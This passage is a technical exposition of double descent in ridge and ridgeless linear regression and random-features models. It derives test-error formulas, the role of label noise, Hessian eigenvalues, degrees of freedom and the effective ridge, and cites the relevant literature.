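In the ridgeless limit above the threshold (α > 1), the terms containing λ vanish from the quadratic, which leaves V = 1/(α − 1). Then V/(1 + V) = 1/α, and E = σ²/(1 − 1/α). Below the threshold (α < 1), dropping those terms would make V negative. V instead grows without limit as λ shrinks, and λV tends to 1 − α. Then V/(1 + V) tends to one, and E = (σ² + (1 − α)²)/(1 − α). The training error is E/(1 + V)², by the leave-one-out argument.

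| Ridgeless limit | α < 1 | α > 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error E | (1 − α) + σ²/(1 − α) | σ²α/(α − 1) |
| Training error | 0 | σ²(α − 1)/α |
| Squared length q | α + σ²α/(1 − α) | 1 + σ²/(α − 1) |

Above the threshold, the training error is σ² multiplied by 1 − 1/α, and the test error is σ² divided by the same factor. With twice as many samples as weights, for example, the training error is half of σ² and the test error is twice σ².

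With σ² = 0.1, the test error falls from 1.10 with no data to 0.63 at α = 0.68, rises to infinity at α = 1, and returns to 0.63 only at α = 1.19. A student with 1,000 weights therefore does no better with 1,188 samples than with 684. Between α = 0.9 and α = 1.1, the student does worse than one that always predicts zero. Hastie and colleagues give the general limits of this range, which are 1 − σ² and 1 + σ² in the present notation. When the noise is at least as strong as the signal, a ridgeless student with fewer samples than weights never does better than predicting zero.

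The noise causes the whole peak. If σ² = 0, the error is 1 − α below the threshold and zero above it. Misfit from a non-linear teacher also counts as noise. Rocks and Mehta found that the variance of the part of the teacher's output that no linear student can fit is added to σ² in the test-error formulas.

Hastie and colleagues obtained the same ridgeless curve from random matrix theory, without replicas or message passing. They write it in terms of d/n and leave σ² out of the error. Their proof also allows non-Gaussian inputs, provided the coordinates are independent and identically distributed with mean zero, variance one and a finite moment of order slightly above four.

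*Large deviations for linear regressions* (Bartolucci, Caccioli and colleagues, 2026) provides a second check, using the replica method on the same teacher and student with σ² = 1. For least squares, it gives 1/(α − 1) for both the response and the average squared weight error, and 1 − 1/α for the training error, all in agreement with the table. Its response for ridge regression solves the quadratic above.

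Their main question was how far a single dataset can stray from the typical training loss. The ordinary replica calculation sends the number of copies to zero. Bartolucci and colleagues made it shrink in proportion to 1/β instead, which gives the full distribution of the minimum loss and not only its typical value. Let ξ be half the sum of squared residuals, divided by d. For least squares, the probability of observing ξ decays as exp(−dψ(ξ)), with

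ψ(ξ) = ξ − ξ* − ξ* log(ξ/ξ*), ξ* = (α − 1)/2.

Simulations with 300 weights and 400 samples, run on 1.1 billion random datasets, showed excellent agreement with the theory. In this case, the exponent dψ is 9.7 for a loss half the typical size and 15.3 for a loss twice the typical size. A Gaussian approximation around the typical value would give 6.3 and 25, so it overstates the chance of the low loss and greatly understates the chance of the high one. These results cover the training loss and do not give the distribution of the test error.

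### With a ridge

The next table gives the predicted test error for σ² = 0.1 at several ridge strengths.

| α | Ridgeless | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 1 | infinite | 5.06 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

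A very weak ridge changes little except close to the threshold, where it makes the peak finite. At α = 1 and small λ, the error is roughly σ²/(2√λ), so a ridge a hundred times weaker makes the peak about ten times higher. With λ = 0.01, the error dips to 0.58 near α = 0.8, rises slightly to 0.61 near α = 0.95, and then decreases without rising again. The columns for λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 have no such bump. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025) shows the same pattern in simulations, with a sharp peak at a ridge of 10⁻⁵ and a much smaller one at 10⁻¹.

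### The best ridge strength

Of the ridge strengths in the table, λ = 0.1 gives the lowest error in every row, and it is also the noise variance. To see why, take one eigenvector of the Hessian XᵀX/d, with eigenvalue h, and write w* for the teacher's weight along it. The student's weight is

(h·w* + √(σ²h)·ξ)/(h + λ),

where ξ is a standard Gaussian that comes from the label noise. For isotropic inputs the eigenvectors point in random directions, so w*² averages to one, and the expected squared error along this direction is

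(λ² + σ²h)/(h + λ)².

Its derivative with respect to λ is 2h(λ − σ²)/(h + λ)³. For any positive h, the error falls until λ = σ² and rises afterwards. The same λ is thus best for every direction, and so for every α. (For a teacher of squared length ρ, the optimum is σ²/ρ.)

At λ = σ², the error along each direction reduces to σ²/(h + σ²). The average of 1/(h + λ) over all directions is V, so

E = σ²(1 + V).

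Dividing the quadratic by V gives λV + λ + α − 1 − 1/V = 0. The left side increases with both V and α, so more data must lower V. E falls as V falls, so the error has no peak.

Too strong a ridge can be worse than none. The earlier worked example, with σ² = 0.25, used λ = 1, which is four times the optimal strength. Its test error was 0.509, compared with 0.5 without a ridge and 0.425 at the optimal λ = 0.25.

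### Does tuning always remove the peak?

*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves a stronger result that does not need the proportional limit. For isotropic Gaussian inputs, any fixed teacher and any finite n and d, an extra sample never raises the expected test error of optimally tuned ridge regression. This holds because adding a row to X cannot lower any eigenvalue of XᵀX, and each term σ²/(h + σ²) falls as its h rises. The paper also proves that the error never rises with n for any fixed λ above the optimum, as in the column for λ = 1.

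The guarantee fails in a counterexample by Nakkiran and colleagues, where the inputs are non-Gaussian, the noise variance depends on the input, and even optimally tuned ridge regression gets worse with more samples. For correlated Gaussian inputs, they proved that the error does not increase with more samples if the penalty is adapted to the inputs' covariance, which can be estimated from unlabelled data. They conjectured that the ordinary ridge penalty is enough for these inputs.

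*Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* (2023) addresses this conjecture by proving that, in the proportional limit, the error of optimally tuned ridge regression never rises as n/d grows. The proof averages many ridgeless students, each trained on a random subset of the data. At any fixed ratio of subset size to d, the average improves as the full dataset grows, and the same holds for tuned ridge regression. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) plots the same behaviour for the lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the weights. With a fixed penalty, the error of either method can still peak.

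In practice σ² is unknown, so λ has to be chosen from the data. One option is leave-one-out cross-validation, which picks the λ with the lowest average error on left-out samples. Hastie and colleagues proved that choosing λ this way gives the same limiting error as the optimal λ. In a large problem the method does not require retraining, because the leave-one-out error is the training error multiplied by (1 + V)², and V can be computed from the Hessian.

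*Mitigating multiple descents* (2022) proposes a remedy that works for any learning method, including those with no penalty to tune. It uses cross-validation to check whether training on fewer samples would lower the error, and discards data if so. For the ridgeless student with σ² = 0.1, this would replace the peak with a flat error of 0.63 between α = 0.68 and α = 1.19. A tuned ridge does better at α = 1, where it reaches 0.37 by using all the samples.

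Adding a ridge penalty sometimes increases the error. Hastie and colleagues studied correlated inputs in which many features are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables that determine the labels, up to noise. When the features far outnumber the samples, the error is lowest as the ridge strength λ goes to zero. Their explanation is that the noise in the features already acts as a ridge. According to earlier work cited in *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent*, the best ridge strength can even be negative.

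Test error that always falls with more samples need not fall with larger models. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a student on a random projection of the input onto d dimensions, and proved that increasing d never raises the test error if the ridge penalty λ is tuned. Hastie and colleagues studied a student that uses only the first d of the teacher's features, where each further feature adds less to the signal. With n fixed and λ tuned, the test error appeared to be lowest near d = n, where the ridgeless student does worst. Beyond that point, the additional features carry too little signal to make up for the extra weights the student must estimate.

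### Bias and variance

The formula E = σ² + λ²V² + q̂V² splits the error into label noise, squared bias and variance. Each trained weight equals m times the teacher's weight w* plus Gaussian noise of variance q̂V². Averaging the student over many training sets removes this Gaussian noise and leaves m·w*. The average student misses a fraction 1 − m = λV of the teacher, so the squared bias is λ²V². The variance q̂V² measures how much individual students scatter around the average.

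In the ridgeless limit the squared bias is (1 − α)² below the threshold and zero above it. The variance is α(1 − α) + σ²α/(1 − α) below and σ²/(α − 1) above, as Rocks and Mehta also found. For σ² = 0.1:

| α | Label noise | Squared bias | Variance due to the inputs | Variance due to the noise | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
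| 1.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Below the threshold, the ridgeless student is biased even though it has the same form as the teacher and no penalty. Its weights lie in the span of the n training inputs, which covers only a fraction α of all directions, so on average it recovers α·w*. Loureiro describes this as a self-induced ridge, in which the ratio λ/V̂ tends to 1/α − 1 instead of zero and the student shrinks the teacher as if it had infinitely many samples and a ridge of that strength. The variance due to the inputs arises because each training set spans different directions.

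Authors divide these terms differently. Hastie and colleagues hold the inputs fixed and average only over the label noise, so their bias is 1 − α, the sum of the table's squared bias and its variance due to the inputs. Rocks and Mehta object that such definitions fail to reproduce the classical trade-off between bias and variance, and blame them for much of the disagreement in the literature. Under both definitions, the total error is the same and the bias stays finite. Loureiro's lecture notes state that the bias and the variance both diverge at α = 1, but this appears to be a slip, because the general formula in the same notes gives a bias of 1 − α.

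The error along a single eigenvector shows why only the variance diverges. The bias term λ²/(h + λ)² is never more than one, however small h is, because the worst a student can do through shrinkage is to miss the teacher's weight entirely. The noise term σ²h/(h + λ)² becomes σ²/h when λ goes to zero, and this has no upper limit as h shrinks. (At h = 0 itself the noise term is zero.)

Rocks and Mehta measured how small h becomes. For the most weakly covered direction in each training set, they compared the spread of the training inputs with that of fresh inputs. The ratio was about 0.7 in an example with more samples than weights, and about 0.006 at the threshold. With more weights than samples it rose to 1.9, because each input then has a large component outside the span of the others. Along this direction, a student at the threshold has to extrapolate from training inputs whose spread is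 more than a hundred times narrower than that of the test inputs.

A ridge limits the noise term to σ²/(4λ), reached in directions where h = λ. At the optimal strength λ = σ², label noise therefore adds at most a quarter of the teacher's average squared weight to the error in any direction.

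## Why does the curvature vanish at the threshold?

In the equations, the response V and the effective curvature V̂ describe the curvature of the whole problem. They are nearly reciprocal, since V = 1/(λ + V̂), where λ is the ridge strength. At the threshold, V̂ vanishes and V diverges as λ goes to zero.

Eliminating V from the ridge equations leaves a quadratic for V̂,

V̂² + (λ + 1 − α)V̂ − αλ = 0,

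which has one positive root. When α > 1 and λ is tiny, the term αλ is negligible and V̂ is close to α − 1. When α = 1, the equation becomes V̂² + λV̂ = λ, so V̂ is close to √λ. When α < 1, V̂² is negligible and V̂ is close to αλ/(1 − α). The values of V follow from V = 1/(λ + V̂).

| | α = 1.1 | α = 1 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V̂ at λ = 0.01 | 0.159 | 0.095 | 0.055 |
| V̂ at λ = 0.0001 | 0.101 | 0.00995 | 0.00089 |
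| V̂ at λ = 0.000001 | 0.100 | 0.0010 | 0.000009 |
| **V̂ for small λ** | α − 1 | √λ | αλ/(1 − α) |
| V at λ = 0.01 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| V at λ = 0.0001 | 9.9 | 99.5 | 1,009 |
| V at λ = 0.000001 | 10.0 | 999.5 | 100,009 |
| **V for small λ** | 1/(α − 1) | 1/√λ | (1 − α)/λ |

In the ridgeless limit, V̂ falls to zero as α decreases to one and stays at zero for all smaller α, so V is infinite for all α ≤ 1. The test error is infinite only at α = 1, so a diverging response cannot fully explain the peak.

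The table also shows how close to the threshold a problem must be for the penalty to matter. Near α = 1 the root is approximately ½[(α − 1) + √((α − 1)² + 4λ)], so the ridge dominates when α is within about 2√λ of 1. For λ = 0.0001, this is α between 0.98 and 1.02. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, found the same square root in the test error, which is roughly σ²/√((α − 1)² + 4λ) near the threshold. They derived it from the dynamics of stochastic gradient descent, without using the fixed-point equations. In their simulations with 10,000 samples, the rescaled errors fell on a single curve when the ridge was weak and deviated from it when the ridge was stronger.

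### The curvature left to one weight

If we hold every weight except weight k fixed, the curvature of the loss along weight k is |X_k|²/d, where X_k is the k-th column of the input matrix X and has n standard Gaussian entries. This curvature is close to α, so it does not vanish at α = 1.

When w_k moves, however, the other weights readjust to keep the loss low, and they can cancel any change in the predictions that lies in the span of their d − 1 columns. Only the part of X_k outside that span raises the loss. X_k is a random vector in n dimensions with about one unit of squared length per dimension, and the other columns span d − 1 of those dimensions, so the part outside the span has squared length of about n − d + 1. Dividing by d gives α − 1 in the limit, which is V̂.

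The curvature vanishes at the threshold because, once n falls below d, the other weights can cancel the effect of any one weight on the training predictions. With d = 1,000 and n = 1,100, the curvature along a single weight is 1.1 if the other weights are held fixed and about 0.1 if they readjust. With n = 1,001, these values are 1.0 and 0.002. With n = 999, the other 999 columns span the whole space of predictions, so they can reproduce that weight's column exactly, and the curvature is zero when the other weights readjust.

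### The spectrum of the Hessian

The eigenvalues of the Hessian show how this loss of curvature spreads over directions. For isotropic inputs in the proportional limit, the eigenvalues h of XᵀX/d follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which dates from 1967. They fill the interval from h₋ = (√α − 1)² to h₊ = (√α + 1)², with density

√((h₊ − h)(h − h₋))/(2πh).

Rocks and Mehta rederived the law with the cavity method and compared it with simulated matrices at α = 8, 1 and 1/8. The eigenvalues lie between 3.3 and 14.7 at α = 8, but reach down to zero at α = 1.

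The response V is the average of 1/(h + λ) over all d directions. Above the threshold, V tends to the average of 1/h in the ridgeless limit, so 1/V tends to the harmonic mean of the eigenvalues. The eigenvalues have ordinary mean α and harmonic mean α − 1. The harmonic mean gives most weight to the smallest values, so it can vanish while the ordinary mean hardly changes.

V̂ is much larger than the smallest eigenvalue, h₋. At α = 1.1, V̂ is 0.1 while h₋ is about 0.0024, and at α = 1.01, V̂ is 0.01 while h₋ is about 0.000025. As α falls to one, V̂ shrinks in proportion to α − 1 and h₋ in proportion to (α − 1)². No single direction dominates V. Integrating the eigenvalue density at α = 1.1 shows that the roughly 16 per cent of directions with eigenvalues below 0.1 together contribute 84 per cent of V.

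*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) uses the formula for the mean trace of the inverse of a Gaussian covariance matrix. In the notation used here, this formula gives the exact average of the ridgeless V for finite problems, d/(n − d − 1). With d = 1000 and n = 1,100, the average is 10.1, compared with the limiting value of 10. With n = 1,002 it is 1,000 instead of 500. The limiting formula is thus accurate until the sample count comes within a few dozen of the threshold.

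At α = 1 the density near zero is close to 1/(π√h). The fraction of eigenvalues below a small number ε is about 2√ε/π, so a problem with 1,000 weights has about six eigenvalues below 0.0001. Averaging 1/(h + λ) with this density gives 1/√λ, the scaling in the table. Roughly, a fraction of order √λ of the directions has curvature below λ, and each contributes about 1/λ, so together they add a term of order 1/√λ to the average.

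Below the threshold, n samples can constrain only n directions, so d − n eigenvalues, a fraction 1 − α of the total, are exactly zero. As n falls further below d, the remaining eigenvalues move away from zero again, which looks odd because there are fewer data. These nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX/d equal those of XXᵀ/d, the n × n matrix of overlaps xᵢ·xⱼ/d between samples. Its diagonal entries are close to one, and its off-diagonal entries are random numbers of size about 1/√d. When n is much smaller than d, the off-diagonal entries have little effect, and all the nonzero eigenvalues are near one. As n grows, their combined effect increases until some combination of samples almost cancels, and at n = d the lowest eigenvalue reaches zero. At α = 1/8 the nonzero eigenvalues lie between 0.42 and 1.83, and at α = 0.9 the lowest is 0.0026.

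The response splits accordingly:

V ≈ (1 − α)/λ + α/(1 − α).

The zero eigenvalues produce the term that diverges as λ shrinks, and the nonzero eigenvalues produce the finite term, which grows large only near the threshold. For isotropic data, the nonzero eigenvalues extend down to zero at a single value of α, and *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* gives this as the reason for the single peak.

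Huang and Deng describe the same event as a change in the shape of the set of weights with zero training loss, and compare it to phase transitions in constraint problems. For the linear student with noisy labels, this set is a flat space of dimension d − n when n < d, a single point when n = d, and empty when n > d.

### Degrees of freedom

The degrees of freedom of a fit are the number of directions in which the labels can move it. *Implicit Regularization Paths of Weighted Neural Representations* (2024) defines them for ridge regression as the trace of the matrix that turns training labels into fitted predictions, and notes that they never exceed the number of samples or of features. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h, the ridge student keeps the fraction h/(h + λ) of the unpenalised fit. Adding these fractions up gives the degrees of freedom, and dividing by d gives

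average of h/(h + λ) = 1 − λV = VV̂.

VV̂ is therefore the fraction of weight directions that the data determine. In the ridgeless limit, this fraction equals α below the threshold and one above it.

The trace can also run over samples. If one label changes by δ, the left-out prediction μ stays the same, and the fitted prediction z = (μ + Vy)/(1 + V) moves by δV/(1 + V). The degrees of freedom are therefore nV/(1 + V). Setting this equal to dVV̂ and dividing by dV gives V̂ = α/(1 + V), which is the curvature equation for the square loss. The equation thus amounts to counting one quantity in two ways, and a rearrangement makes its meaning plainer:

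V̂ = α − VV̂ = (n − degrees of freedom)/d.

The effective curvature V̂ is the number of samples left over, per weight, after the fit has used its degrees of freedom. With 1,100 samples and 1,000 weights, a ridgeless fit leaves 100 samples, so V̂ = 0.1. At or below the threshold, it uses every sample, so V̂ = 0. A ridge restores some curvature by reducing the degrees of freedom the fit uses. At α = 1 and λ = 0.01, the fit uses only 0.905 degrees of freedom per weight, so V̂ = 0.095.

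The degrees of freedom do not peak. In the ridgeless limit they equal the smaller of n and d, which has a kink at the threshold but no jump. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) finds that versions adapted to fresh random test inputs are also continuous at the threshold, although the prediction error diverges there. One of these versions is largest exactly at the threshold. The parameter count therefore determines where the error peaks, but the height of the peak depends on the reciprocal of the degrees of freedom left over.

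The same count gives a meaning to the relation

training error = test error/(1 + V)²,

which Loureiro and colleagues state for correlated inputs too. Since V/(1 + V) is the degrees of freedom divided by n, the factor 1/(1 + V) is the fraction of samples left over. At α = 1.1 it is 1/11, so the training error is 121 times smaller than the test error. With σ² = 0.1, they are 0.009 and 1.1. A student close to the threshold can therefore have a reassuring training error and a terrible test error at once.

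### Three susceptibilities

In physics, a susceptibility is the change in a system per unit of a small disturbance. Rocks and Mehta define three for the trained student, each for a different disturbance, and two of them equal V and 1/(1 + V).

| Susceptibility | Disturbance and what moves | Present notation | α > 1, ridgeless | α < 1, small λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ν | Gradient of the loss; learned weights | V | 1/(α − 1) | (1 − α)/λ + α/(1 − α) |
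| χ | Label noise; training residuals | 1/(1 + V) | 1 − 1/α | λ/(1 − α) |
| κ | Teacher's weights; weight errors | λV | 0 | 1 − α |

Each is the trace of a matrix divided by the matrix's size, so it averages the effect of a disturbance on the matching quantity, such as the effect of one sample's noise on the same sample's residual. The last row is the fraction λV of the teacher that the average student misses.

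Rocks and Mehta interpret two of these susceptibilities as fractions of samples or weights. Above the threshold, χ is the fraction of samples one would have to remove to reach zero training error, which is (n − d)/n. Below the threshold, the coefficient of 1/λ in ν is the fraction of weights beyond the number needed for a perfect fit. They attribute overfitting to the finite part of ν, which diverges together with the variance. They also suggest measuring these susceptibilities in deep networks, where ν is still the trace of an inverse Hessian, and expect the values to differ from the linear case but follow the same pattern.

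### The effective ridge

A student with a vanishing penalty may still behave as if it had a sizeable one. Consider correlated inputs, with variance c along some principal direction. On average, the ridge student recovers a fraction

V̂c/(λ + V̂c) = c/(c + λ/V̂)

of the teacher's weight along it. The ratio λ/V̂ is the effective ridge. For isotropic data it tends to zero above the threshold, behaves like √λ at the threshold, and tends to (1 − α)/α below it, where it is Loureiro's self-induced ridge.

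According to *Dimension free ridge regression* (2022), the predicted bias and variance depend on λ only through the effective ridge. The paper classifies problems by the ratio of the actual ridge to the effective ridge. This ratio lies between zero and one in the paper's normalisation and corresponds to V̂/α here. Ridge regression is practically a minimum-norm fit when the ratio is near zero, and the penalty dominates when it is near one.

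For small λ and α < 1, the effective ridge takes whatever value makes the degrees of freedom equal to n:

Σ_k c_k/(c_k + λ/V̂) = n.

Suppose a student has 100 weights, 50 along directions with variance 1 and 50 along directions with variance 0.01, and learns from 60 samples. The equation gives an effective ridge of about 0.033. The student recovers 97 per cent of the teacher along the high-variance directions and 23 per cent along the low-variance ones, which account for about 48 and 12 of the 60 degrees of freedom.

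An older explanation of this effect treats the strong directions as the real data and the weak ones as the source of a ridge. *The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators* (2023) calls that approach insightful but inexact. The paper instead replaces the original regression with a simpler "effective" one, whose fixed-point equation gives the exact amount of shrinkage, and predicts that the same method will work for other interpolating fits. It has already been applied to the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. An effective ridge also appears when there are fewer features than samples. In *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models* (2020), a ridgeless student with P random features and more than P samples closely matches a ridge regression on infinitely many features, and the effective ridge sets the degrees of freedom to P.

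*Shrinkage to Infinity* (Freeman, 2025) explains why lengthening the minimum-norm fit increases its test error on isotropic data without noise, even though the fit is too short. In this case the fit is the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of the inputs, and multiplying it by c gives a test error of 1 − 2cα + c²α, which is smallest at c = 1. Dividing by α would remove the bias, but at α = 0.5 it would double the error from 0.5 to 1. With label noise of variance σ², the best factor is (1 − α)/(1 − α + σ²), which is below one. At α = 0.9 and σ² = 0.1 it is 0.5, and halving all the weights lowers the test error from 1.10 to 0.65.

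Inflating the fit can help when d is far larger than n, the input variances are very unequal, and the teacher is concentrated on the strong directions. The effective ridge then shrinks the strong directions too much, because they matter far more than the others. Freeman proves this benefit for a broad class of covariances and also finds it on several real datasets.

### Why a large response is not enough

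If σ² = 0 and the teacher is linear, the ridgeless test error is 1 − α below the threshold and zero above it. The error is continuous at α = 1, where V diverges and the lowest eigenvalue reaches zero. The next table compares this case with σ² = 0.1. The "finite part" of V excludes the term (1 − α)/λ.

| α | V, ridgeless | Finite part of V | Test error, σ² = 0 | Test error, σ² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
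| 0.5 | infinite | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | infinite | 9 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | infinite | 99 | 0.01 | 10.01 |
| 1.01 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 10.10 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |

On both sides of the threshold,

test error = noiseless error + σ²(1 + finite part of V).

Noise in the training labels adds an error of σ²/h along each eigenvector with eigenvalue h > 0 and none where h = 0. The average of this error over all directions is σ² times the finite part of V. The signal adds no such error, because the teacher's weight w* produces a force h·w* along the eigenvector, and dividing by the curvature h gives w*, however small h is.

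Li and Goldenfeld reach the same conclusion for α > 1 from the training dynamics. With all samples used at every step, their susceptibility is V, and the final test error is σ²(1 + V). For α < 1 they also let training start from random weights. The data never move the weights along the zero directions, so a fraction 1 − α of the starting weights' squared length survives in the final error. With q₀ for the starting variance, the test error is

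(1 − α)(1 + q₀) + σ²/(1 − α).

At α = 0.5 with σ² = 0.1, starting at q₀ = 1 raises the error from 0.70 to 1.20. This extra error shrinks to zero as α approaches one, so it does not contribute to the peak. Simulations with 1,000 samples matched the predictions on both sides of the threshold. The end of training is very slow near α = 1, where the curvature is small.

A peak therefore requires small but nonzero eigenvalues and a part of the labels that the student cannot represent. Rocks and Mehta showed in simulations at α = 1 that this part need not be noise. With noise-free labels from a linear teacher, the student recovered the true relationship along the most weakly covered direction. When the teacher instead applied a tanh function to its output, still without noise, the student badly overfitted that direction.

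For a teacher tanh(ν) with ν a standard Gaussian, rescaled so that its linear part has variance one, the part that no linear function of the inputs can reproduce has variance of about 0.075. This part acts like label noise with σ² = 0.075, and at α = 1.1 it produces a test error of 0.82 even though the labels contain no noise.

Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, extend the link between eigenvalues and test error beyond linear models. They use influence functions, a first-order approximation from robust statistics, to estimate how much the loss on a new sample falls when that sample is added to the training set. This gives a lower bound on the test loss that is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian. The bound holds only if some test samples have a nonzero loss gradient at the trained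 weights, so it does not apply to the noiseless linear student above the threshold, whose error is zero on every sample.

The first-order step is questionable near the threshold, where each sample almost determines its own prediction. In ridge regression, adding a sample changes its loss from ½(y − μ)² to ½(y − μ)²/(1 + V)², while the influence-function estimate of the new loss is ½(y − μ)²(1 − 2V). This estimate is negative once V exceeds ½, which in the ridgeless limit happens for every α between 1 and 3. The approximation is accurate when samples are plentiful and each one barely affects the fit. The bound is better evidence that small eigenvalues matter in networks than of how high the networks' peak should be.

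## Where does the threshold lie for random features?

In plain linear regression, the number of weights equals the input dimension d. The random-features model, which Belkin and colleagues used on MNIST, lets the two differ. It is a neural network with one hidden layer of p units. The first-layer weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the p second-layer weights.

For an input x, hidden unit j computes the feature

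z_j = φ(f_j·x/√d),

where f_j is a vector of d independent standard Gaussians and φ is the activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, φ(u) = max(u, 0). The student predicts a·z/√p and learns the p weights a by ridge regression. The teacher is still linear in x, with ρ = 1 and label noise of variance σ².

Two ratios now describe the problem, weights per sample (p/n) and input coordinates per sample (d/n = 1/α). Both stay fixed in the proportional limit.

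### A linear part plus noise

The six equations assume Gaussian inputs. Here the student's inputs are the features, which are far from Gaussian (half of all ReLU features are exactly zero). To get around this, theorists split each feature into parts. Its argument u = f_j·x/√d is a standard Gaussian for large d, and we can write

φ(u) = μ₀ + μ₁u + remainder, with μ₀ = E[φ(u)] and μ₁ = E[uφ(u)].

The remainder has mean zero, is uncorrelated with u, and has variance μ*² = E[φ(u)²] − μ₀² − μ₁². The solvable model replaces the remainder with μ*g, where g is a standard Gaussian drawn independently for each unit and sample.

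The remainder is actually a fixed function of x, but Mei and Montanari (2019) explained in *The generalization error of random features regression* why it still behaves like noise. The arguments of two units have a correlation c = f_i·f_j/d, which is about 1/√d. The linear parts have the same correlation, and the Gaussian model keeps it. The remainders have no linear term, so their correlation is only of order c², or about 1/d. They proved that, for ridge regression, the original model and the Gaussian one have the same limiting test error. The Gaussian replacement fails for some other data and features.

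For the ReLU, μ₀ is about 0.40, μ₁ is 0.5 and μ*² is about 0.091. The constant μ₀ has no effect on the limiting error, and without a penalty only the ratio of nonlinear to linear variance matters:

λ* = μ*²/μ₁² = 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.363.

The ratio λ* is about 0.075 for tanh and zero for a linear activation. Removing the constant from each feature and dividing by μ₁ gives f_j·x/√d + √λ*·g_j. The feature covariance is FFᵀ/d + λ*I, where the rows of F are the vectors f_j. The equations of Loureiro and colleagues apply to any covariance of this form.

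### Why the error peaks at p = n

The rewritten feature has the same form as a label in plain linear regression, y = w*·x/√d + ε. The random vector f_j takes the place of the input, x takes the place of the unknown teacher, and λ* is the noise variance. The p features are therefore p noisy samples of the d unknown coordinates of x. Optimally tuned ridge regression, which has λ equal to the noise variance, leaves a squared error of λV per coordinate. The features therefore leave a share B(p/d) of the teacher's output unexplained, where B = λ*V and V is the response at ridge strength λ* and sample ratio p/d. From the quadratic for V,

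B(a) = ½[1 − a − λ* + √((1 − a − λ*)² + 4λ*)].

With no features B is 1. For the ReLU it falls to 0.45 at p = d and 0.10 at p = 4d.

In the Gaussian model the unexplained part is independent of the features, so it acts as extra label noise. The student is then doing ordinary least squares with p weights, n samples and noise variance σ² + B(p/d). Correlations between the features make no difference, because least squares without a penalty gives the same predictions after any invertible mixing of its inputs. The earlier ridgeless formula, with n/p in place of α, gives for p < n

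test error = (σ² + B(p/d))/(1 − p/n).

The error diverges at p = n for any d. Because B is positive at any finite width, this happens even when σ² = 0 and the teacher is linear, a case in which plain linear regression has no peak.

Rocks and Mehta found the same in the Hessian. Its smallest nonzero eigenvalue falls to zero along the line p = n for every value of d/n, and the error no longer diverges at n = d. This happens because the nonlinear part gives every direction in feature space a variance of at least λ*, so weakly covered directions appear only when the number of samples is close to the number of features.

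If the features do not span the whole feature space, the threshold depends on their rank, the number of independent directions they cover. In *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2025), the test error contains a factor that diverges when the rank equals the number of samples. Random projections show the resulting peak in test error. A linear echo state network, a recurrent network with fixed random weights, has no peak because its memory of past inputs fades quickly and its features have low rank.

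The split between bias and variance again depends on the definition. Mei and Montanari use the same definition as Hastie and colleagues, which counts the misfit B as part of the bias, so both the bias and the variance diverge. Rocks and Mehta's definition counts the misfit as variance, because it pushes students trained on different inputs in different directions. The bias then stays finite and keeps falling as p grows.

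### Beyond the threshold

For p > n, Mei and Montanari's ridgeless formula simplifies to

test error = E_ridge + (σ² + B(n/d))/(p/n − 1),

where E_ridge is the error of ridge regression on the raw inputs, with n samples and ridge strength λ*. The second term is the cost of a finite width, and it falls steadily as p grows. The next table takes a ReLU student with n = 4d. With σ² = 0.1 these are the proportions that Rocks and Mehta simulated, with 512 samples and at least 1,000 runs per point.

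| p/n | Test error, σ² = 0 | Test error, σ² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.2 | 0.54 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| infinite | 0.014 | 0.14 |

With σ² = 0.1, the first minimum is 0.647, near p = 0.44n. The second descent falls below that value at about p = 1.4n and ends at 0.139, partly because conditioning improves. *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)* (2026) reports that the effective condition number, which compares the largest and smallest curvatures, typically decreases as a student gets more random Fourier features.

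The first descent needs enough data. Rocks and Mehta saw the usual double-descent shape only when d < n. The formula for p < n gives a more specific condition, that the error falls at small p only if n/d exceeds (1 + σ²)(1 + λ*), which is about 1.5 in this example. With fewer samples, the error rises from the start because each new feature increases variance more than it reduces misfit.

In Mei and Montanari's plots, the lowest error always occurs at infinite width. Comparing the two formulas shows when this holds for a ridgeless student. The second descent ends below every error to the left of the threshold exactly when

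σ² < n/d − 1 + 2λ* + 2B(n/d).

For the ReLU, this means σ² < 3.9 at n = 4d and σ² < 1.6 at n = d. Above these noise levels, a student that always predicts zero does better than any interpolating one.

### The implicit ridge

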